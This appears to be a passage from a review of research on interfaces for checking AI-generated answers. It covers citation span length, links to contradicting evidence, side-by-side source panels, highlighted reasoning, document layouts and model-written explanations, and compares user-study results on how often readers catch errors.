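The interface can highlight a cited sentence directly in plain text, but for a PDF it gets only the page number, so it has to search that page for the quoted words. Anthropic notes that the feature doesn't cite images, so a claim based on a chart has no link to that chart.

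A confirmed quotation or a working link proves that a passage exists and lets the reader compare it with the claim. It doesn't prove that the passage supports the claim, because a model can quote a real sentence about something else. It also doesn't prove that the model used the passage to write the answer. Kambhamettu and colleagues call their links synthetic because GPT-4 finds the passages only after writing the summary. SymGen is a partial exception, because the printed value comes from the linked field.

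### How long an evidence span should be

In *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show why the length of a cited span matters, using a question about when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The answer, 1981, comes from a 92-word paragraph that names the reef in its first sentence. The date appears two sentences later, in a sentence that begins "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981" and then lists threats to "the reef".

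| Highlighted span | Words | What the reader learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "1981" | 1 | The source contains the number |
| The start of the sentence | 8 | Some site gained the status in 1981 |
| The whole sentence | 19 | The site is a reef, though not which one, and it faces several threats |
| The start of the sentence and the one that names the reef | 26 | Everything needed to check the answer |
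| The whole paragraph | 92 | The same, along with fish species, coral loss and a conservation budget |

At four words per second, the paragraph takes 23 seconds to read and the 26 words take six or seven. Over 20 claims, the difference adds up to about five and a half minutes. If the span is too short, the reader has to look back through the text to find out which reef it is, and the link was meant to remove that search. She may instead assume that it is the right one, which could let a wrong answer through in an article about several reefs.

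Chen and colleagues ask annotators to mark the shortest readable fragment that settles the question and, if the fragment doesn't name its subject, the nearest earlier clause that does. Under this rule, a whole sentence was the right span in only 120 of their 800 examples. In 280, the sentence included irrelevant text, and in 400 the annotators needed several separate pieces of text. The researchers chose the examples to cover all three cases and took some from a collection of questions that require facts from several places, so these proportions don't show how common each case is in ordinary use.

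They then trained small models to choose such spans and measured how much the selected words overlapped with those the annotators chose, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.40 before training and 0.65 after. LongCite, a version of the same model trained to cite whole sentences, scored 0.53. The best result was 0.77, for Qwen2.5 7B trained on more examples.

The score doesn't reflect how much a missing word matters. Suppose the annotators mark "The Great Barrier Reef" and the eight words about 1981, 12 words in all. A model that returns only the eight words scores 0.8, which is above the best average in the study, even though it leaves out the reef's name, the one thing the reader needs to know.

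Commercial tools often work with longer units. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot link the sentences of an answer to entire pages. Anthropic's feature can join neighbouring sentences into a longer citation, but a continuous span that includes the reef's name would be three sentences and 62 words long. A developer can supply smaller blocks instead, but must then make sure that each one names its subject.

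### Linking evidence against a claim

If an interface links a claim only to supporting text, the reader may miss a passage that contradicts it. Chu and colleagues' system, eTracer, compares every sentence of an answer with every sentence of the sources and labels each pair as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. It links whole sentences because splitting them into claims can introduce errors. A sentence that is partly true and partly false, like the one about Hurricane Harvey, can therefore have both supporting and contradicting links, but the reader has to work out which part each link concerns.

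eTracer reads the whole answer and all the sources together, which matters most for contradictions. One source sentence may conflict with the answer only in combination with another, and a program that sees a single pair at a time has no way to notice. On the combined measure of precision and recall (F1), eTracer scored 89 out of 100 for contradictions, against 70 for a version of the same model that judged each pair separately.

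Most of these contradictions were artificial. Annotators found only 94 natural ones in 700 answers, so the researchers had people write more than 3,000 others. Of the 24 natural contradictions in the test set, eTracer found 18 and the pair-by-pair version found one.

It did less well with supporting evidence. About 84% of its links to supporting sentences were correct, but it missed 31% of the sentences it should have linked. A missing link can make a correct statement look doubtful and lead the reader to do a full search.

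The accuracy figures for the different systems are not directly comparable, because the researchers measured different things.

| System | What it links | What the researchers measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SymGen | A value to a data field | Share of references to the right field | 99.5% to 99.8% |
| Traceable Text | A claim to a passage | Share of links that physicians judged fully correct | 81% |
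| Chen and colleagues' best model | An answer to part of a sentence | Word overlap with the annotators' span (0 to 1) | 0.77 |
| eTracer, supporting | A sentence to a sentence | F1 against human labels (0 to 100) | 76 |
| eTracer, contradicting | A sentence to a sentence | F1 against human labels (0 to 100) | 89 |

Chu and colleagues also tested whether people use links to contradicting evidence. Thirty participants read AI answers next to their sources and decided whether they would include each sentence with its citation. For 15 of the 35 sentences, the sources contained only support. For the other 20, they also contained a contradiction, and the right decision was to leave the sentence out.

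| What readers had | Contradicted sentences they left out |
| --- | --- |
| The sources alone | 27.9% |
| Links to supporting sentences, in green | 23.4% |
| Links to supporting and contradicting sentences, in green and red | 51.9% |

With both kinds of link, readers caught more than twice as many conflicts as with supporting (green) links alone. They also accepted 85.8% of the sentences that had only support, more than with green links alone, so the red links didn't just make them more suspicious. With the formulas from the first section, these two rates give a d′ of about 1.1. The small drop from 27.9% to 23.4% may be chance (p = 0.135), but it gives no evidence that supporting links helped readers notice conflicts.

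Human annotators made the links in this study so that eTracer's mistakes would not affect the comparison. Readers who rely on eTracer's own output would miss some conflicts that it failed to link. Even with correct links and the contradicting sentence highlighted in red, participants accepted nearly half of the contradicted sentences.

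## Showing the linked source text beside the answer

Once claims have evidence spans, the interface has to show both where a reader can compare them. With adjacent panels, the reader doesn't have to remember the claim while reading the passage. Designers still have to decide when to show the connection between the panels and how to display a claim that has none.

### Panels, hovering and scrolling

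Traceable Text, the tool from the previous section that links summaries to medical notes, puts the summary in one panel and the note in the other. Linked claims are light blue, and hovering over one turns it and its source passage a deeper blue. In an example from Kambhamettu and colleagues, a summary reports a mostly normal examination "apart from an abnormal heart sound". Hovering over those words highlights "SEM at apex radiating to axilla", a doctor's shorthand for a heart murmur, which a patient couldn't find by searching that paragraph for "heart".

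Hovering takes almost no effort, and the reader never leaves the answer. But the highlight disappears when the pointer moves on, phones have no pointer, and the passage has to be on the screen already. Traceable Text could keep the passage on the screen because its notes are short.

When the source is long, the interface also has to scroll to the cited passage. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for lawyers who work from transcripts of sworn testimony. The nine transcripts in the paper average about 3,760 lines. The prototype stores the page and line numbers for each fact, and clicking a citation takes the reader to those lines.

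When an answer draws on many long documents, a permanent panel for each is impractical. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) opens the panel only on request. A reader first sees short excerpts under a claim, and can then press a button to open the research paper beside the answer, scrolled to the highlighted passage. Other passages in the paper that bear on the claim appear in a fainter colour.

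In their lab study, 15 doctoral, medical and master's students had ten minutes to review the evidence for one claim. They opened a median of 20 excerpts in the source, or one every 30 seconds. Six also looked at parts of a paper beyond the excerpt they had opened. Afterwards they rewrote the claim from memory, and a grader who didn't know which tool they had used scored these versions 4.00 on average, compared with 2.87 for versions written after using a chat-with-papers tool. The design combined several features, so the panel may explain only part of the difference. The students were also asked to improve a claim, which is a different task from catching a false one.

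Links can also run from the source to the answer. In Traceable Text, hovering over a passage in the note highlights the matching claim in the summary, which helps a patient who gets stuck on a term while reading the note. The interface hides these backlinks until the reader hovers or holds down a key that reveals them all. Any passage that stays plain while the key is down has no counterpart in the summary, so the reader can see roughly what the summary left out. The prototype by Farzi and colleagues explicitly lists facts from the transcript that the summary lacks or only partly covers, and the lawyer decides which to add.

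### What a claim with no highlight means

Highlights that appear from the start also give a meaning to the text without them, and that meaning changes from tool to tool.

| Tool | What a highlight means | What no highlight means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traceable Text | The claim has a linked passage | The note may not contain the claim |
| Legal deposition prototype | The text lacks support or has a faulty citation | The software found no problem |
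| Gemini's double-check feature | Green: a Google search found similar content. Orange: it found different content, or nothing relevant | Too little information to judge, or no factual claim |

An unmarked sentence is therefore a warning in Traceable Text and a good sign in the legal prototype. In Gemini, it could be an opinion or a factual claim that the search couldn't settle, according to Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*. Gemini's orange mark is also ambiguous, because readers must click on it to learn whether a web page contradicts the claim, and some orange claims have no page to open.

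An unlinked claim in Traceable Text is also ambiguous, because the model may have invented the claim or failed to link it. Missing links are still useful warnings as long as they are rare. If a tool linked only half of its claims, readers would soon learn to ignore the missing links.

A highlight can also make a partly supported claim look fully supported. In one example from Farzi and colleagues, a summary gives the value of a life insurance policy as $10 million. The cited testimony contains the $10 million but doesn't mention life insurance, so their prototype rates the citation as accurate but insufficient. Without that rating, a lawyer might find the number in the highlighted lines and check no further. Farzi and colleagues present the prototype as a design and did not test it on lawyers.

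### The Traceable Text experiment

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested their links on readers. They recruited 21 people, 16 of them through a university's patient and family advisory council, and excluded one who didn't finish from the statistics. The median age was 60. Each participant answered eight questions, each about a different medical note and its summary. They had the links for half of the questions, and the summary and note without links for the other half.

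The first four summaries contained real GPT-4 errors that contradicted the note or added information that wasn't in it. Physicians had validated the other four, and the participants knew this. Each question had five options, any number of which could be right, and an answer was marked correct only if the participant chose exactly the right set. Random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

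| | With links | Without links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers, summaries with errors | 70% (28 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Minutes per question, summaries with errors | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Correct answers, validated summaries | 90% (36 of 40) | 75% (30 of 40) |

On the summaries with errors, the links raised the share of correct answers by more than 57 percentage points and cut the time by over a third. Readers without links got seven in eight answers wrong, even though they also had the note and it was only about 300 words long.

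Neither reported confidence nor reported task difficulty changed significantly. Readers who answered 5 of 40 questions correctly felt about as sure as readers who answered 28 of 40. SymGen's links to basketball statistics raised confidence slightly without improving accuracy. Ranking the two designs by reported confidence would therefore have put SymGen's first, even though only the other design improved accuracy.

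For the validated summaries, the rise from 75% to 90% was only six more correct answers and was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The study was too small to show whether the rise was real. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that links merely made people distrust the summaries, because distrust should have lowered scores when the summaries were right.

The effect is large partly because of how the researchers built the task. They wrote tricky questions that required participants to notice and resolve a disagreement between the summary and the note, whereas in ordinary reading nobody asks a question that points to the faulty claim. Errors were also more frequent than usual. Every summary in the first half of the experiment had an error, but when medical residents reviewed 34 GPT-4 summaries, they reported fabrications in three and claims that went beyond the note in three.

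The score also measures something slightly different from error detection, because a participant who went straight to the note could answer correctly without noticing that the summary was wrong. Participants never had to accept or reject a claim. Only four summaries were faulty, so the size of the effect may depend on those particular errors. The notes were short, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about a 60-page report.

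At the end of the session, participants read one of their own medical notes for five to ten minutes with no questions to answer. Six started with the summary and followed links into the note, and three of those tried every link. Five started with the note and used the summary to explain it. Only two used links in both directions, mainly to check whether the summary was true. All 20 agreed or strongly agreed that they would use the interface in future, but many valued it as an aid to understanding.

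Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a false claim look well supported, and that convenient links into the note could discourage people from reading all of it.

### Highlights inside the model's own reasoning

A second experiment shows that matching highlights can make checking worse. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested a technique called Highlighted Chain of Thought, which works in two steps:

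1. The model repeats the user's question and puts tags around the facts it considers important.
2. It writes out its reasoning and puts the same tags around each place where it uses one of those facts.

A program turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a price in the question has the same colour as that price in the reasoning. The reader can see which facts the model used and where.

The researchers recruited 63 students, who each judged whether 10 answers were correct. These came from a pool of 120 answers to arithmetic problems and questions about short passages, and half of the pool was wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them. Participants had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or look anything up. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they come from applying the formulas in the first section to the group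 averages.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per answer | 47 | 62 |
| Correct answers that participants accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that participants rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| d′ (discrimination) | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| c (higher means rejecting less) | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Participants who saw the highlights worked about a quarter faster but accepted 45% of the wrong answers, against 28% in the other group. The change in c shows that they were more willing to accept answers in general. They also seem to have been worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the 0.3 difference in discrimination is uncertain because it comes from averages like these.

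Scores varied widely between participants. On a rough calculation with about 31 people per group, the 17-point drop in error detection is probably not due to chance, but the 6-point gain on correct answers could be.

Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as rejected if the participant ran out of time, which complicates the comparison. The group without highlights was slower and so presumably ran out of time more often, which would have raised both its error detection and its false alarms. The rule probably doesn't account for the whole gap. That group rejected 21% of the correct answers. Even if all of those rejections were timeouts, and timeouts were just as common on wrong answers, the group's error detection without them would be about 65%, still 10 points above the group with highlights. The rule could explain more of the gap if wrong answers took longer to judge.

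Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights should still help overall, because models are usually right. They estimate a reader's accuracy on a whole set of answers as

P = M × H₁ + (1 − M) × H₂

where M is the share of the model's answers that are correct, H₁ is the reader's accuracy on correct answers and H₂ is the reader's accuracy on wrong ones. Averaged over the tasks they considered, the estimate is about three points higher with highlights.

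Like any overall accuracy score, the formula has a weakness when errors are rare. At the rates from the experiment, if 90 of 100 answers are right, a reader with highlights judges about 81 or 82 correctly and a reader without them about 78. But the reader with highlights accepts an average of 4.5 of the 10 wrong answers, compared with 2.8 for the other reader. The gain comes entirely from rejecting fewer right answers, 14 instead of 19. That may be a good trade for someone sorting through trivia questions, but a bad one for a pharmacist checking doses. If the model is right less than about 75% of the time, the highlights lower overall accuracy too.

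### Why the two results differ

One possible explanation is that Traceable Text links to independent text, a doctor's note shown unchanged, while Highlighted Chain of Thought links the model's reasoning to the model's own copy of the question. But this difference is smaller than it sounds, because the user's question also existed before the model answered it, and half of the questions came with a passage to read. In both systems, a model chose what to highlight. SymGen's links also led to independent data, and they didn't help readers find more errors.

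A more promising explanation is that Traceable Text's links could reveal a mismatch by taking the reader to the sentence that contradicts the summary. Nguyen and colleagues give four examples of wrong answers that participants accepted, and in each, the reasoning repeats facts from the question correctly.

| Question | Correct answer | Model's answer | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many field goals did a kicker make in the fourth quarter? | 3 | 2 | The model missed a third goal later in the passage and left it without a highlight |
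| In how many regions did an uprising start? | 3 | 6 | It also counted the regions to which the uprising spread |
| How much money is missing for a ¥420 festival if a club pays a fifth and the organiser has ¥90? | ¥246 | ¥330 | It never subtracted the ¥84 from the club |
| How long does fog take to cover a city, at 241 minutes for each of 17 stretches? | 4,097 minutes | 4,100 minutes | It multiplied wrongly |

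In the festival problem, the colours match ¥420 to ¥420 and ¥90 to ¥90, but the missing subtraction has no colour because there is nothing in the text to highlight. In the field goal question, the highlights draw the reader's attention to the two goals the model counted and away from the one it missed. In both cases the matches are accurate, but they don't show that the answer is correct.

The eTracer study in the previous section fits this account, because readers noticed more conflicts only when they also had links to the contradicting sentences. SymGen fits it less well, because its labels exposed the planted errors but did not help readers detect them.

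Participants in the two experiments also had different tasks. Those in the Traceable Text study had to answer a question that they could get right only by consulting the note. Those in Nguyen and colleagues' study gave a quick verdict under a time limit, and when the colours all matched, they had an easy reason to say "correct". Neither team varied the kind of error while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered most.

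If ordinary links help by making mismatches visible, they should work well for wrong numbers and names but poorly for wrong conclusions. For example, an answer about the capercaillie scheme could correctly report a 130% rise in chicks per hen and then conclude that the adult population had more than doubled. The link from "130%" would lead to a sentence that confirms the figure, making the conclusion look better supported than it is.

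### Arranging 60 documents

With many sources, the reader needs to know which document to look at before she can compare anything. Xu and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of documents matters by comparing three versions of Summary Verification Space that had the same links, claims, labels and evidence highlights and differed only in document layout.

The first version, a strong baseline, was a ranked list similar to the source panels in ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM. Clicking a summary sentence reordered the list by relevance to that sentence, scrolled each relevant document to its best match and collapsed unrelated text. The second version was the topic map described earlier, which puts similar documents close together.

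The third arranged the documents around the summary. A document's horizontal position depends on its strongest similarity to any summary sentence, so the most relevant ones are nearest to the summary panel. Its vertical position depends on which part of the summary it matches:

position = Σ j × w(j) / Σ w(j)

In this formula, j is the number of a summary sentence, and w(j) is the document's strongest similarity to that sentence. Suppose a summary has five sentences, and an article matches the first at 0.8, the second at 0.2 and the others not at all. Its position is (0.8 + 0.4) / 1.0 = 1.2, near the top. The tool ranks the documents by position and spaces them evenly. The method works less well for an article that matches only the first and last sentences, both equally, because its position of 3 suggests that it is about the third sentence.

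Eighteen people completed ten tasks with each of the three layouts. Each layout had a different collection of 60 news articles, and the order of the layouts varied.

| | Ranked list | Topic map | Summary-based map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers (of 10) | 6.33 | 8.61 | 8.61 |
| Minutes for all tasks | 12.25 | 10.68 | 8.24 |
| Reported confidence (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 6.24 | 6.31 |
| Mental demand (lower is easier) | 4.11 | 2.83 | 2.17 |

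Both maps raised the score by more than two points. Participants were also four minutes faster with the summary-based map than with the list, a reduction of about a third, while the smaller reduction with the topic map could be due to chance (p = 0.07). They described the summary-based map as easy to read because position showed relevance directly. Several found the topic map less intuitive for judging which document mattered most.

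Most of the gain, however, is in one of two groups of tasks. Seven of the ten tasks were about relevance, such as naming the topics in the collection or choosing the document closest to the summary. The other three were about whether the sources backed the summary. The figures below are changes in the percentage of participants who answered correctly, compared with the ranked list.

| Task | Topic map | Summary-based map |
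| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the topics in the documents | +78 points | +72 points |
| Estimate how many documents discuss a topic | +61 points | +56 points |
| Find the document most relevant to the summary | No clear change | +33 points |
| Choose the documents behind a sentence's label | No clear change | No clear change |
| Find the claim that the sources contradict | +17 points, weak evidence | No clear change |
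| Find the claim with no evidence either way | No clear change | No clear change |

The first two tasks account for more than half of the overall improvement with either map. They are useful for noticing that a summary skipped a subject, but readers can do both without checking any claims. Of the three tasks about support, accuracy improved only on finding the contradicted claim. It rose 17 points with the topic map, a net gain of three people out of 18. This evidence is weak because the test across all three layouts found no significant difference for that task.

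Confidence did not track accuracy here either. When participants chose the documents behind a sentence's label, they were half a point more confident on the seven-point scale with the summary-based map than with the list, but no more accurate.

Xu and colleagues conclude that their design beats the list on both relevance and support. The overall score is consistent with that, but the individual tasks show a clear benefit only for relevance. With one question per task and layout, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in spotting bad claims. There may also have been little to improve, because a map doesn't help readers who have already found the claim and its highlighted evidence.

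The tasks about support were also easier than real checking. Participants knew that one of the claims was contradicted or lacked evidence, and they only had to find it. In every layout, the summary panel showed the model's label for each claim, so a participant could answer by finding the matching label. Xu and colleagues display the reasons and evidence behind each label so that people can catch the model's mistakes, but their tasks didn't measure how often readers overrule a wrong label.

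## Giving quoted passages or a written explanation

Once an interface has found the evidence for a claim, it can show the source's own words or have a model explain why the claim is right or wrong. Suppose an answer about the capercaillie scheme says that breeding success rose by 35%. With a quoted passage, the reader sees the article's sentence about 130% more chicks per hen and has to notice the mismatch herself. A written explanation could point out the mismatch for her, but it could also describe the article as showing a clear improvement in breeding, which is true and makes the 35% sound right.

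Quoted passages save readers from searching for the relevant text. An explanation also saves them from comparing that text with the claim, and it often suggests a verdict. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities of an explanation: whether people find it clear and convincing, whether it reflects how the model reached its output, and whether it helps people do their task. Checking a claim also depends on whether the explanation reports the source correctly. A reader who cannot see the source can judge little more than how convincing the explanation sounds.

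### Full text, passages or an explanation

Irons and colleagues compared the two designs with a third option, the full source. They recruited 162 US adults online and put 54 in each of three groups. Everyone judged 15 AI answers, five about each of three news articles on threatened species. The answers gave details such as the location of the study, the technology it used and its main finding. A click next to an answer opened a side panel, and each group saw something different there:

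- The first group saw the whole article as a PDF that they could search.
- The second group saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer. The researchers picked them with BM25, a formula from search engines that scores a text by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight.
- The third group saw an explanation written by a language model.

Only the first group could open the full article. The researchers dropped data from people who rarely opened the panel, so the results cover only readers who looked at the help they were given.

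| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct verdicts | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Reported confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the supporting information (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

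The explanation cut the time per answer by 45% compared with the full article, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Confidence was the same in all three groups.

The acceptance rates tell the groups apart. About 70% of the answers were right, so a group that accepted 86.5% must have accepted many wrong ones. The exact share follows from the table. Accuracy counts the right answers that readers accepted and the wrong ones that they rejected, while acceptance counts the right and the wrong answers that they accepted. Subtracting one from the other removes the right answers:

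accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (share of wrong answers rejected − share of wrong answers accepted)

For the explanation group, the left side is 80.8 − 86.5 = −5.7 points. Dividing by 0.3 gives −19 points, so these readers rejected about 40.5% of the wrong answers and accepted 59.5%. The same arithmetic for the other two groups, and the formulas from the first section, give approximate values of d′ and c for all three.

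| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers rejected (error detection) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| d′ (discrimination) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| c (higher means rejecting less) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

Readers given an explanation caught half as many errors as readers given passages. Discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, was nearly the same in all three groups. The big difference was in the criterion, because the explanations mainly made people more willing to accept whatever answer they saw.

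These figures come from group averages, including the 30% share of wrong answers. If a group's true share was 28% or 32%, its error detection would change by about two points at most. The explanation group's d′ is less certain because it depends on the tiny share of right answers that those readers rejected. If they rejected 1% instead of 2%, their d′ would be 2.1, the highest of the three.

Irons and colleagues also tested accuracy on the wrong answers directly. The explanation group did significantly worse than the full-article group, by 1.18 standard deviations, and worse than the passages group, by 1.78. (The paper misnames the passages group in the second comparison, but no other group fits.) These results agree with the derived gaps, which were 33 and 40 points respectively.

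Overall accuracy did not show the problem because the groups made different kinds of mistakes. In an average session of 4.5 wrong and 10.5 right answers, a reader with an explanation missed 2.7 errors and rejected 0.2 right answers. A reader with passages missed 0.9 errors and rejected 1.7 right answers. The totals were close, at 2.9 and 2.5 mistakes.

Speed doesn't make up for the missed errors either. If the average times hold for every verdict, people checking with passages would catch about 26 errors an hour, compared with about 17 with either of the other two designs. This estimate is rough because the researchers measured time only for correct verdicts.

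### What the explanations were

The prompt used to generate the explanations probably accounts for part of the result. It gave the model the article and the answer, with the instruction to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. Sometimes the model instead generated an explanation of why the answer was incorrect, and Irons and colleagues left those explanations in. Some of the errors that readers caught may therefore have already been identified in the explanation.

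Participants were told that the explanation came from a different AI, which would check the answer and say whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact, GPT-OSS 20B wrote both the answer and the explanation, and was prompted to defend the answer. Readers who believe an explanation is an independent check have good reason to accept it.

So the experiment is a fair test of interfaces that generate a justification for every answer, but a less fair test of interfaces that ask a model whether the answer is right. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that present evidence without recommending a decision.

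All three groups judged answers from the same AI with the same error rate, but readers given explanations rated their trust in that AI more than a point higher on the seven-point scale. They trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. Across all participants, trust in the AI correlated with accepting its answers (0.57), while trust in the supporting information had almost no relation to acceptance (0.06). A developer who asked users only whether they trusted the explanations would have missed the increase in trust in the AI.

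Participants rated their trust only at the end, so it is unclear whether trust led to acceptance or the reverse. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have accepted more answers first and then concluded that the AI must be accurate.

However, readers who saw the passages wrongly rejected about one right answer in six. The researchers found the paragraphs with a search query that contained the answer, which may explain both these rejections and the high error detection. For the false answer that the capercaillie study took place in Alberta, Canada, the search would return paragraphs that never mention Alberta, and a reader could reject the answer for that reason. But if the search missed the paragraph that supports a right answer, the reader might reject that answer for lack of support too.

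### Answers that need several passages

In a further, exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues separated simple answers from synthesised ones. The simple answers gave a location or a technology. The synthesised answers listed or summarised the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

For simple answers, accuracy did not differ between the groups. For synthesised answers, readers with the full article were significantly more accurate than readers with an explanation. They were also more accurate than readers with passages, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08 after correcting for multiple comparisons). Compared with readers who had the full article, readers with explanations accepted far more synthesised answers, and readers with passages accepted fewer.

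Three paragraphs may not be enough to check an answer. For example, the correct answer on threats to the capercaillie names pine martens and other predators, shifts in spring weather and the resulting loss of eggs and chicks. If the three best-matching paragraphs are all about pine martens, the reader has no evidence about the weather and has to guess. The lower acceptance rate suggests that readers in this position tended to reject the answer, though Irons and colleagues offer this explanation only as speculation.

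Splitting the answer into claims and retrieving passages separately for each might solve much of this problem, but the experiment didn't include this approach. Participants had to give one verdict on a whole list, even if only one item was wrong. An easier remedy is to keep the full article one click away from the passages, as Irons and colleagues imply when they propose letting users choose among several kinds of support.

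The participants were members of the public who were paid about 12 dollars an hour to read popular science. The researchers say that professional data curators may be harder to persuade.

### Explanations and links in chatbot answers

The CSIRO readers never saw a source and an explanation together. Kim and colleagues tested every combination in the larger of their two studies, an experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Theta's answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, three links to web pages, both, or neither, and everyone saw one right and one wrong answer of each kind.

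The researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so that participants would need the help. As a result, Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they again apply the earlier formulas to group averages.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
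| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Confidence after a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| d′ | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, which shifted the criterion toward acceptance, as in the CSIRO data. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, so they improved discrimination and barely changed the criterion. When readers had both explanations and links, they rejected wrong answers about as often as with no help, but felt more confident.

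When Theta explained its answer, readers also rated how well it justified the answer almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51). Explanations also made readers less likely to question wrong answers. When a wrong answer came without an explanation or links, 65% of readers wrote a follow-up question they wanted to ask, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

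Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had any, so few can have gained much from the links' content. When the answer was wrong, those who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that gap may come from differences between the two groups. Some treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, and 29 wrote that they had rejected an answer from Theta because it had no links. That habit would mislead them with a chatbot that attaches links to every answer.

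Readers rejected wrong answers more often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. Readers rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 16.7% of those with a consistent one, so they still accepted about seven in ten of the answers with contradictory explanations. The contradictions arose by accident in particular questions, so the questions themselves could explain part of the difference.

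### Convincing wrong explanations

An earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found that explanations help when they are right and do harm when they are wrong. The 80 participants each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool each other with statements about Wikipedia articles. Five groups of 16 had different kinds of help. The passages were the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search model ranked highest. GPT-3.5 read the same paragraphs and wrote the explanations, each giving a verdict with reasons. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

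The table sorts the claims by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right, including for the groups that never saw it.

| What readers saw | Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| An explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and an explanation | 87% | 43% |

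Overall, readers were about equally accurate with explanations (74%) and passages (73%), but they took only 1.0 minute per claim with explanations, compared with 2.5 with passages. When the explanation was wrong, readers followed it about two times in three and did worse than people with no help.

The task differed from checking an AI answer, because the claims came from people and the AI's mistakes were in the help it gave readers. But the readers' problem was much the same, because they had a fluent argument for a wrong conclusion and nothing to compare it with.

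How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong. The highlighting study's formula weights accuracy on right and wrong answers by how common each is. Under this formula, explanations give higher overall accuracy than passages when the model is right more than about 70% of the time, and passages do better below that. Current models are right more often than GPT-3.5 was, so explanations would now have a larger advantage in overall accuracy. But if people follow a newer model's mistakes as readily, they would still be misled just as often when it is wrong.

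Readers who rejected a wrong explanation often did so because they noticed that it contradicted itself, which fits the Brazil example. One explanation called a claim false and then gave facts that confirmed it. Si and colleagues found such contradictions in about 41% of the cases where readers with only an explanation overruled a wrong one. Better models probably contradict themselves less often, which would give readers fewer chances to spot errors this way.

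### Arguing both sides

To counter overreliance, Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two short explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false, and showed them side by side. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims that had misled readers, but fell from 87% to 73% on the others because readers no longer had a single verdict to follow. Showing both explanations was no better than showing the passages.

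A false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre's 2,326 wins ranked third in history shows the difficulty. The explanation for the claim repeated that he ranked third, the explanation against it ranked him fifth, and both cited Wikipedia. A reader with only these texts can see that they disagree about his rank, but she can't tell which is right. With a link to the source sentence, she would know from the disagreement exactly what to look up. Si and colleagues didn't test giving readers explanations on both sides together with passages.

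Sometimes an argument was weak enough to show that it was wrong. Told to argue that a true claim about Neptune was false, the model wrote that 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13 moons". In other cases both explanations reached the same verdict despite the prompt, and readers usually adopted that verdict. About 27% of the reasons readers gave for their decisions were of this kind, while 42% were about which side sounded stronger. Judging by strength works only if the model argues better for true claims than for false ones.

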